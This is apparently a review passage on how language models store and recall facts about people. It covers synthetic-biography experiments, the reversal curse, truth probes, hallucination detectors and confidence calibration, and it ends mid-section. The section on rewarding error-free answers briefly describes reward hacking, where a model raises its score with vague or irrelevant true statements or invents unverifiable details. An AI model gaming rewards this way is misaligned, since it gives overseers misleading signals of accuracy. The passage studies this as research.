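In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. A program chose nearly all of these details at random, so a person's university gave no clue to their birthday. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about fifty wordings.

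Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a smaller set of questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested it with the same kinds of question about the other half. The model had been trained on those people's biographies, but not on any questions about them.

| What the model read about each person | Correct answers |
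|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but could answer few questions about it. A larger model and 1,350 passes through the text did not solve the problem.

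Results from a probe suggested why sentence order mattered so much. In the fixed order, the employer came fifth, and the probe could not read it from the model's activations until just before it appeared in the text. The model had apparently associated the employer with everything before it, as in "someone born on this date, in this city, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta". That association helps little with a question that gives only the name. The model did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. When wording and order both varied, the probe could read all six facts as soon as the model had processed the name.

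Training on well-documented people also helped the model recall obscure ones. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, then fine-tuned the model on questions about only the celebrities. Accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. Adding a general text collection instead did not help, so the extra text seems to need a form similar to the biographies. A real engineer with one obituary might therefore benefit from the many obituaries of better-known engineers.

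### How a model learns to tell people apart

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed similar models throughout training. They used a new combination of sentences for each biography and reserved some wordings for testing, so a model could not score well by reciting text it had seen.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned which answers were common, for example which universities existed. Its performance then stayed flat, sometimes for a long time, because it still gave everyone roughly the same probabilities for each university. It connected particular people with particular facts only in the third phase. The flat phase lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

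During that phase, the model was learning to use the person's name when predicting a fact. It does this through attention, which lets it draw on earlier words. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had completed this phase, the delay disappeared. Mentioning some people more often than others also shortened the delay, which partly explains the celebrity effect. But too much imbalance slowed learning about the people mentioned less often.

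When the model learned to link names to facts, it also began to confidently predict wrong birthplaces and employers for people it had never read about. It was still less confident about these people than about those in its training text.

### Asking the question backwards

A model can also learn a fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about made-up celebrities. Some sentences began with the name, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others began with the description. Each set had 30 facts, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the name and description in the same order.

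| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Models trained on sentences that put a person's name before a description gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when asked who fit the description. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that saw other facts in both orders during training. The models could make the inference when the sentence was in the prompt, so the weakness lies in what they store during training. If a training sentence mentions "Daphne Barrington" and then her film, predicting the next word gives a model practice at producing the film from her name, but not her name from the film.

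Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities. They then reversed only the pairs it had got right, and when given the parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4 may have withheld some names because of privacy training, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

Questions about inventions should have the same asymmetry. Training on "Elisha Otis invented the safety elevator" helps a model answer "What did Elisha Otis invent?", while training on "The inventor of the safety elevator was Elisha Otis" helps it answer "Who invented the safety elevator?" Famous inventions appear many times in both orders, but a minor inventor may appear only in an obituary that begins with the name. A model could then describe the invention when asked about the person but fail to name the person when asked about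 the invention. Li and Shi found this pattern for software with little-known creators but did not test whether word order caused it.

However, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a fact does not always make a fair test, because the original fact must support the reversed answer. "Edison invented the phonograph" gives one answer to "Who invented the phonograph?", but a model asked what Edison invented can correctly name something else.

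In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that standard next-word training still produces the reversal curse in controlled experiments. Accuracy on reversed facts stayed near 0%, even when models had seen many other facts in both orders. Training models to restore hidden words raised accuracy on the made-up celebrities to 45.0% for a model that reads left to right and 86.4% for one that reads in both directions, but accuracy returned to zero if training never hid the name. Even the successful models represented the two directions of a fact quite differently, so they seem to have stored each fact twice.

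*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes reversal failures to word order, having ruled out poor understanding of inverse relations. In its experiments, training on both orders almost removed the gap. Adding more text is a less certain remedy because many facts remain rare even in trillions of words, so *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed also training on reversed text, with names kept intact.

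The gap is much smaller in the leading developers' most capable models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models without search on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text that led up to it. On stored facts, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original order and 74% in reverse. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original order, so the models could recognise names they had failed to produce.

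### Counting documents about real people

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often real facts appear in training text. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The method is rough. They read 300 documents found this way for various questions, and a third contained the answer while another 27% contained something relevant.

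BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. People who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that those questions were not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the higher accuracy.

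One estimate, extrapolated from BLOOM's results, was that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B, to do well on rare facts. That now looks too pessimistic. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Recall was the larger problem. Without reasoning, the model recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

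These results do not mean that frontier models have stored nearly everything about obscure people. Anyone with a Wikipedia page is well documented compared with most patent holders. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that failures on rarely recorded knowledge persist.

Calderon and colleagues provide the best evidence of how far the findings from artificial biographies apply to frontier models. Allen-Zhu and Li's model could recite a biography but not answer questions about it. Similarly, GPT-5 sometimes completes a Wikipedia passage but fails to answer the corresponding question. Models at both scales can therefore probably store a fact without being able to recall it when asked.

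The percentages from the artificial experiments do not carry over to general-purpose language models recalling real people. The experiments used models with well under a billion parameters, which were trained almost entirely on biographies and answered without reasoning. Real facts are also connected, so a birthplace helps a model guess a nationality. The 96.6% score after five varied biographies does not suggest that five obituaries would make a real inventor easy to recall. The experiments also cannot explain errors about disputed credit, because each fictional person has one correct employer, with no competing claims.

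### A model trained on text up to 1913

Restricting a model to old texts is another way to control what it has read. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of this text came from books in Harvard's library. They then described events from before the 1913 cutoff and asked the model to explain each one and give its year. The strict score requires the right year and at least one correct detail not in the description, while the relaxed score requires only the detail.

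The table compares it with Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. "Tuned" means fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, before tuning | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned | 6.2% | 20.3% |
| Talkie-1930, before tuning | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| Talkie-1930, tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% |

A corpus of 54 billion tokens was evidently too small for reliable recall of dates under these conditions. Corpus size is not the whole explanation, though, because Talkie-1930 had almost five times as much text and still scored only 2.9% before tuning. Tuning may have trained it to use facts it had already stored, much as the questions did for Allen-Zhu and Li's model. The modern AI models its developers used in the tuning may also have supplied some facts about earlier events. Luo and colleagues, by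 contrast, limited TypewriterLM's sample answers almost entirely to words from old source passages.

The test also favours events that matter to modern readers. Luo and colleagues took events from Wikipedia's timelines and kept only those that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could date and explain. The model could do both for 81% of the candidates, including events after 1913. An author in 1850 may have written little about an event that later became famous, or may have used another name for it.

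Keeping later facts out of the training data was also difficult. TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably because the corpus included later volumes of a series that began in 1882.

### Adding facts after pretraining

A developer could try to fill gaps by fine-tuning a finished model on the missing facts, but facts added in post-training may make it harder for the model to use those it learned in pretraining. Calderon and colleagues raise this possibility, citing *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, a 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues.

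Zucchet and colleagues later observed this kind of damage directly. They took a model that had learned about 64,000 invented people and fine-tuned it on new ones. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Adding more new people made the damage worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

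The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a much simpler network without attention behaved the same way, so the new facts seem to have disturbed the stored associations themselves. Fine-tuning on people already in the model's training data did not cause this harm, and it raised accuracy on rarely mentioned people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

The switch to biographies of new people was unusually abrupt. Zucchet and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a large model forgot facts more gradually, and suggest this was because its training text had changed less. A developer who adds a few biographies to a varied training mixture should therefore expect less forgetting, but would still need to check that the model can recall people from its earlier training.

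### Rewarding answers without errors

Post-training can also reduce errors without teaching a model new facts, by training it to leave out what it is unsure of. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, did this with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The model wrote several answers to each request, a program retrieved passages from related web pages, and a second model checked each whole answer against those passages. An answer received a reward of 1 if the passages contradicted nothing in it and 0 otherwise, and training made the higher-scoring answers more probable. Training also penalized the model for drifting too far from its original version, which discouraged it from earning the reward with very short answers.

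The share of false or unsupported claims in biographies, measured with a method similar to FActScore, fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The biographies made fewer than half as many claims as before, but nearly as many correct ones.

| Average per biography | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| Correct claims | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Other claims, by subtraction | 21.2 | 5.0 |

Dividing these averages gives error rates of 71% and 37%. These are lower than the published rates, possibly because the published rates are averages of the percentages for individual biographies. By either calculation, the model still made many errors, but it had not simply stopped answering.

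On short questions about facts of varying popularity, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of responses, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues required the model to guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as before training. It had therefore kept its knowledge and become more selective about when to answer. Training encouraged this because "I don't know" contradicts no document and so receives the full reward.

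Other rewards had worse side effects. Rewarding the share of supported claims reduced errors in biographies to 51.7%, but the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it fell to 53.9. The model had learned to raise its share of supported claims by making vague or irrelevant true statements. Rewarding overall quality, as judged by another model, increased errors in biographies to 80.4%.

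The all-or-nothing reward penalises only claims that the retrieved passages contradict, which is a weakness when the claims are about obscure people. Chen and colleagues left out training requests for which they found fewer than three web pages. If a developer included requests about an engineer whom the web barely mentions, the model could invent a birthplace and still receive the full reward.

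## What a model's internal activity shows about truth

The training experiments showed that a model can store a fact and still fail to give it when asked. Its answers therefore don't fully show what it has learned, and many researchers study its internal activity instead. As a model processes a text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in a series of steps, called layers. If the lists for true sentences differ systematically from those for false ones, a program could flag a wrong birth date before a reader relied on it. Some researchers also claim that a model "knows" when it is wrong, which is much harder to establish.

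### How a probe works

Azaria and Mitchell built their True-False dataset to look for such a difference. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model a statement, such as "Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language", and record the activations at its last token in one layer. In OPT-6.7B this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Do the same for every statement on five of the six topics, and attach the label "true" or "false" to each list.
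3. Train a small neural network, the probe, to turn each list into a score between 0 and 1, high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. Test the probe on the sixth topic, and count any score above 0.5 as "true".

When inventions are the sixth topic, the probe's training data contains no labelled statements about inventors. To succeed, the probe has to detect something that true statements about cities, animals and inventors have in common, because it cannot have learned which names go with which inventions. The table gives its accuracy on inventions for OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, another model from Meta.

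| Layer (of 32) | OPT-6.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64% | 89% |
| 20 | 73% | 85% |
| 24 | 67% | 78% |
| 28 | 58% | 72% |
| 32 | 57% | 67% |

The probe's accuracy falls towards the last layer, which Azaria and Mitchell expected to deal mainly with choosing the next word. The wording of the statements does not seem to reveal the labels, because the same kind of probe scored only 55% on the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probe also did more than memorise its training examples, since it fitted 86.4% of them with the real labels but only 62.5% after Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random.

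The probe did much worse on the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself, with accuracy between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. It classified about 70% of the sentences as true, though slightly under half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, mostly between 0.8 and 0.9, which raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%. These lower figures are more relevant to a warning system, which would have to classify a model's own writing. Its operators would also need fact-checked sentences to set the threshold.

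### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a simpler pattern in three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used plain statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the two larger models, the points for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Marks and Tegmark averaged each group and took the difference:

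- truth direction = average of true statements − average of false statements

A statement counts as true if its point lies far enough along this direction. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers was more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. The probe was not just measuring how probable a sentence was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the most probable ending of a negated statement is often false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some negated statements.

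Marks and Tegmark also changed a model's activations while it labelled Spanish translations as true or false. Adding the truth direction to the activations for a false statement should make the model call it true. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that labels false statements "true" as confidently as it labels true ones. With a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations, the 13B model scored 0.85 and the 70B model scored 0.81. When they instead subtracted the direction for true statements, the scores were 0.97 and 0.95. This is strong evidence that the models use something along that direction when they judge a claim.

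A probe can be accurate without finding anything the model uses so directly. An ordinary statistical probe, trained on the same statements, classified the translations about as well, but its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52 in the 13B model. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text classified true and false statements poorly, yet scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark could not explain the second result, which makes it less certain that "truth direction" is the right name for what they found.

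In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why next-word training might produce such a direction. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, a model can better predict the next sentence by tracking whether the current one is true. They trained a very small model on such text. It first memorised individual facts, and only much later separated true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. They also found signs of this pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

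This explanation does not require the direction to track truth itself. A myth in otherwise reliable books appears alongside true statements, so a model might well group it with them. Marks and Tegmark accept that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". That distinction matters far more for "Bell invented the telephone" than for the location of a city.

### Where probes fail

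Marks and Tegmark report that Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's fail on statements containing "not". One likely reason is that a probe can learn how closely two names are associated, in which case it would label both "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia" as true. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements to the training data improved accuracy on other negated statements. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against particular probes than against the idea that models represent truth. It also shows that high accuracy on one set of sentences is weak evidence about what a probe has learned.

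Servedio and colleagues closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results, then tried the probes on harder material: their set of inventions with plausible false versions, and the models' own answers to quiz questions. The table shows the best layer in each case.

| Statements | OPT-6.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original inventions | 72% | 88% |
| Inventions with plausible false versions | 62% | 80% |
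| The model's own quiz answers | 58% | 59% |

The probes lost accuracy on the plausible inventions but were more accurate than guessing, so random swaps explain only part of the original success. On the quiz answers they were barely more accurate than guessing, even though Servedio and colleagues had trained them on answers of the same kind. Choosing a better threshold did not help.

To make the quiz test difficult, Servedio and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and kept only those it got right about half the time. They reasoned that the model must have some knowledge of these facts but tended to hallucinate about them. If a model's internal activity ever shows that its answer is wrong, it should do so in cases like these, but the probes could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The test covered only two small models from 2022 and 2023, and GPT-4o mini marked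 the answers, so some labels may be wrong.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that sorting every statement into "true" or "false" is a mistake. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never read about Bissau has no reason to represent it as false. A probe trained on human labels therefore learns what people know rather than what the model has stored. To represent missing knowledge, the researchers wrote statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them "neither". They tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

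Probes that had learned only "true" and "false" often placed the invented cities confidently in one class or the other, even when the researchers gave them a way to be undecided. They also transferred poorly between subjects, and in some settings did worse than asking the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, which has three classes and reads every token of a sentence instead of only the last, performed better and transferred better. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one scale. Pushing activations along the new probe's "true" direction raised the probability of correct endings, with nearly three times the effect of Marks and Tegmark's direction.

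Given Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's result, a low truth score may mean either that the model contains information contradicting a claim or that it contains nothing about the claim. Only the first case resembles knowing that the claim is wrong, and most false birthdays of obscure engineers probably belong to the second. They also class contested claims as neither true nor false, but they did not test any, so we don't know how their probe would classify "Bell invented the telephone".

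### When activations and answers disagree

On the original inventions, OPT-6.7B's probe did far better than the model's own verdicts, which were no better than guessing. Such gaps are the main evidence that models contain knowledge that does not appear in their answers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report even larger gaps for five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used only 50 labelled examples to find a direction in the models' internal activity that indicates correct answers, then used it to choose between options in multiple-choice tests. On TruthfulQA, this method picked the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

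The TruthfulQA result is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because simple rules can pick the right answer about 80% of the time without using the questions. Fifty examples from the test might be enough to find a direction that reflects the style of its right answers. The direction for ordinary factual questions also did not work on TruthfulQA. When Armstrong and colleagues used their method to judge single answers as right or wrong, its ROC-AUC was 69.3, compared with 57.8 for the model's own probabilities and 50 for guessing. The paper has since appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a considerable retreat from the original claim.

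Two other recent papers also found small gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised ROC-AUC by 2.9 points for a Qwen model and 6.0 for a Llama model. On a second task, about whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were below half a point. There was little room for improvement, since the identifier alone gave the Qwen model a score of 98.3.

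*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based only on features of the question, such as its subject and general difficulty. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether an answer would be right. On obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate, but both differences could be due to chance. A probe that appears to detect errors may therefore mostly be detecting hard questions.

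The same paper distinguishes between being correct and declining to answer. A model must compute whether to answer or decline, so its activations have to carry that decision. They need not represent whether the answer is correct, because that also depends on facts outside the model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied what makes a language model answer a question or decline. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each list of activations into a few components, called features, drawn from a very large set. Many features have a recognisable meaning. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, open models from Google, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

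One study asked models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if everything the model said about it was wrong. Some internal features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, to "20 Angry Men" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

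Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Without the changes, the model declined to answer some of the questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them, whatever the type of name, and removing that feature's direction from the model made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In individual examples, the changes made the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player and invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had at first declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

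They also traced part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact, some of its attention components copy information from the name to the place where the answer will appear. The unknown-name feature makes these components attend less to the name. The feature was already present after pretraining, before Google trained the model to decline questions, so post-training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

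*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study by Lindsey and others found similar features, which also influenced whether a model answered or abstained. Together the two studies support an account of how some hallucinations arise. The assistant tends to decline by default, but signals that a name is familiar can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact in question. If the training data mentions several times that Mohammed Racim was an Algerian artist, but not when he was born, his name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model then has to produce some date.

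The account could also explain why Fan and colleagues found more false answers about little-known works than about invented ones. The steering experiments are direct evidence that a familiarity signal can cause a model to make up answers. They are weaker evidence that hallucinations usually begin this way, because Ferrando and colleagues imposed the signal artificially, at about twice the normal overall size of the activations, and did not measure how many ordinary hallucinations it causes.

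### Catching invented names during writing

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and references while a model was writing. To create the training data, they had models write long, detailed answers, including biographies of famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and marked whether it found support. The probe scores every token, and a name's score is the highest among its tokens. The best version also slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make errors easier to detect.

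The table gives ROC-AUC on LongFact, the test made of prompts for long answers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Best measure based on output | 76.0 | 71.4 |
| Simple probe | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| Probe with adjusted model | 89.4 | 90.5 |

These scores are good, but an editor would still have plenty to check. When Obeso and colleagues allowed the best 70B detector to wrongly flag 10% of genuine names and dates, it caught 72% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 genuine items and 20 invented ones, it would catch about 14 inventions, miss six and wrongly flag eight genuine items, so more than a third of its warnings would be false alarms.

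The labels contain errors too. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled items. In a separate test, Claude found 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged items. Obeso and colleagues also treated an item as invented when Claude could not find enough information about it. This rule is reasonable for famous subjects, but it could train a probe to flag real people who have little information about them online.

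The method has another weakness with claims about inventions. In "Bell invented the phonograph", the person and the device are real, and only the relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues targeted fabricated items and acknowledge that errors of this kind often leave no single item to flag. Their probes sometimes caught such errors anyway, and also did well at detecting wrong answers to mathematics problems, so they seem to respond to more than unfamiliar names.

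A probe built into one model worked almost as well on text from other models, usually losing only 2 to 4 points of ROC-AUC. A developer could therefore use one model to monitor several others. But the result weakens the idea that a probe reveals what the writing model "knows", because a probe in a second model can evidently detect most of the same errors from the text alone.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to decide when Llama 3.3 70B should stop and say "I don't know" on SimpleQA. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucination meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

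### Detecting an error without correcting it

In *Detection Without Correction* (April 2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues tested whether errors that can be detected in a model's activations can also be corrected by shifting them towards the side associated with right answers. They used seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, asked 500 trivia questions, and trained a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. Just before the model began to answer, they shifted its activations along the probe's direction, trying six strengths in both directions. No wrong answer became right in any model.

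The contrast with Marks and Tegmark's success is smaller than it seems. Their models only had to choose between "true" and "false", and shifting a model's activations along one direction can change that choice. Correcting a wrong answer to "Who invented the safety elevator?" requires the name Elisha Otis, which a general shift towards truth does not supply. If the model never stored the name, shifting its activations along that direction can't be expected to produce it.

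Even so, a result of exactly zero is suspicious. Roy and colleagues also got zero when the model picked its words partly at random, although repeating a question this way should correct some answers by luck. The shift may have disrupted the answers so badly that none could match the reference. They changed only one layer at a time, at one position in the text, and say that broader interventions might succeed. The experiment is good evidence that this simple method fails, but it does not show that changing activations can never correct a model's answers.

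The probes were also poor at detecting errors. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model gave its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 67.1 and the model's own probability had 75.2. Obeso and colleagues found the opposite for long texts, but they had about 25,000 labelled samples and also tested larger models. On trivia questions, their simple probe for Llama 3.1 8B also scored slightly lower than a measure based on the model's output (91.8 against 93.8). Probes therefore seem to have a clearer advantage in biographies than in short answers.

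For short answers, a probe still has the advantage that it can warn of a likely error before the model writes anything. Roy and colleagues found that the signal was strongest at that point in some of the larger models, but after a correction for testing seven models, the pattern was statistically reliable in only one. Even in that model, the ROC-AUC was 66.3, so many warnings would be wrong. They suggest that a system respond to a warning by abstaining or looking up the answer, since neither requires the model to correct the error from memory.

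## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is of a claim, without access to the model's activations. If about 90% of the claims a model made at 90% confidence were true, a reader could concentrate on checking those it was less sure of. A model's stated confidence helps predict which claims are wrong, but it is usually too high, and other ways of measuring confidence often give different results.

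### Four measures of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model when the painter Mohammed Racim was born. Researchers can measure its confidence in the answer in four ways:

- the probability of the words, meaning the probability the model gives to the text "June 24, 1896"
- a stated percentage, such as "80%"
- hedging in prose, such as "I think" or "probably"
- agreement, meaning how often the model gives the same date when someone repeats the question

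The probability a language model gives a sentence measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording, not how likely the sentence is to be true. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one half, a ten-token sentence would have a probability of about one in a thousand and a twenty-token sentence about one in a million, even if both stated the same fact. Rare words also lower the probability, as does having several ways to word the same answer. A model that always gave Edinburgh as Bell's birthplace, but used four phrasings equally often, would give each one a probability of only 25%.

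A common correction for length is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) instead compares the probability of the same claim under a factual and a non-factual condition, much as Azaria and Mitchell did, so the effects of length and vocabulary largely cancel. If a claim is three times as probable under the factual condition, and true and false claims are equally common, the estimated chance that it is true is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The method greatly improved calibration, but in languages with less training text, neither it nor the methods it was compared with separated true claims from false ones well.

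Hedging is harder to score, because "probably" has no fixed numerical value. A model can also hedge by being less specific. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer would have been true for Kalai's own birthday. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) tested this trade-off between detail and accuracy on SimpleQA. It first changed the marking instructions, because they would have unfairly penalised answers less specific than the reference answer.

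### Calibration error and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are true. Suppose a model makes these ten claims about inventors, each with a stated confidence of either 90% or 60%.

| Claim | Stated confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patented the telephone in 1876 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
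| James Watt died in 1819 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Thomas Edison was born in 1847 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Nikola Tesla was born in 1856 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Grace Hopper was born in 1916 | 90% | No (1906) | 0.81 |
| Elisha Otis was born in 1811 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Samuel Morse died in 1872 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Rudolf Diesel was born in 1868 | 60% | No (1858) | 0.36 |
| Elisha Gray died in 1911 | 60% | No (1901) | 0.36 |
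| Antonio Meucci died in 1899 | 60% | No (1889) | 0.36 |

To find the calibration error, researchers group claims with similar confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a model might give five claims 90% confidence and another five 60%. If four of the first five are correct, accuracy is 80% and the gap is 10 points. If two of the other five are correct, accuracy is 40% and the gap is 20 points. Because the groups are the same size, the calibration error is 15 points.

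- calibration error = (5/10) × 10 + (5/10) × 20 = 15 points

For each claim, the Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score does not require sorting claims into groups.

- Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)² = 2.25/10 = 0.225

Lower is better for both calibration error and Brier score, but the two can rank models differently. If the model had stated 60% for every claim, its calibration error would be zero, because six of the ten are correct. Its Brier score would rise to 0.24, because its confidence would no longer separate the more reliable dates from the less reliable ones. If it had instead stated 80% for the first five claims and 40% for the rest, its calibration error would also be zero and its Brier score would fall to 0.20.

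The number of groups also affects the calibration error, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. They prefer the Brier score because a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *q* and the model states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

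Calibration error and the Brier score don't replace a count of errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could hallucinate every answer and still have no calibration error if it gave each answer 0% confidence. Its Brier score would also be zero, the best possible score. A reader who ignored the percentages would be no better off than one using an overconfident model.

### Stated percentages since 2024

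For *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI asked four of its models to give a best guess and state their confidence in it as a percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it for all four models. GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller versions. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), which used similar questions about software, also found that more confident answers were more often right but that every model overstated its accuracy.

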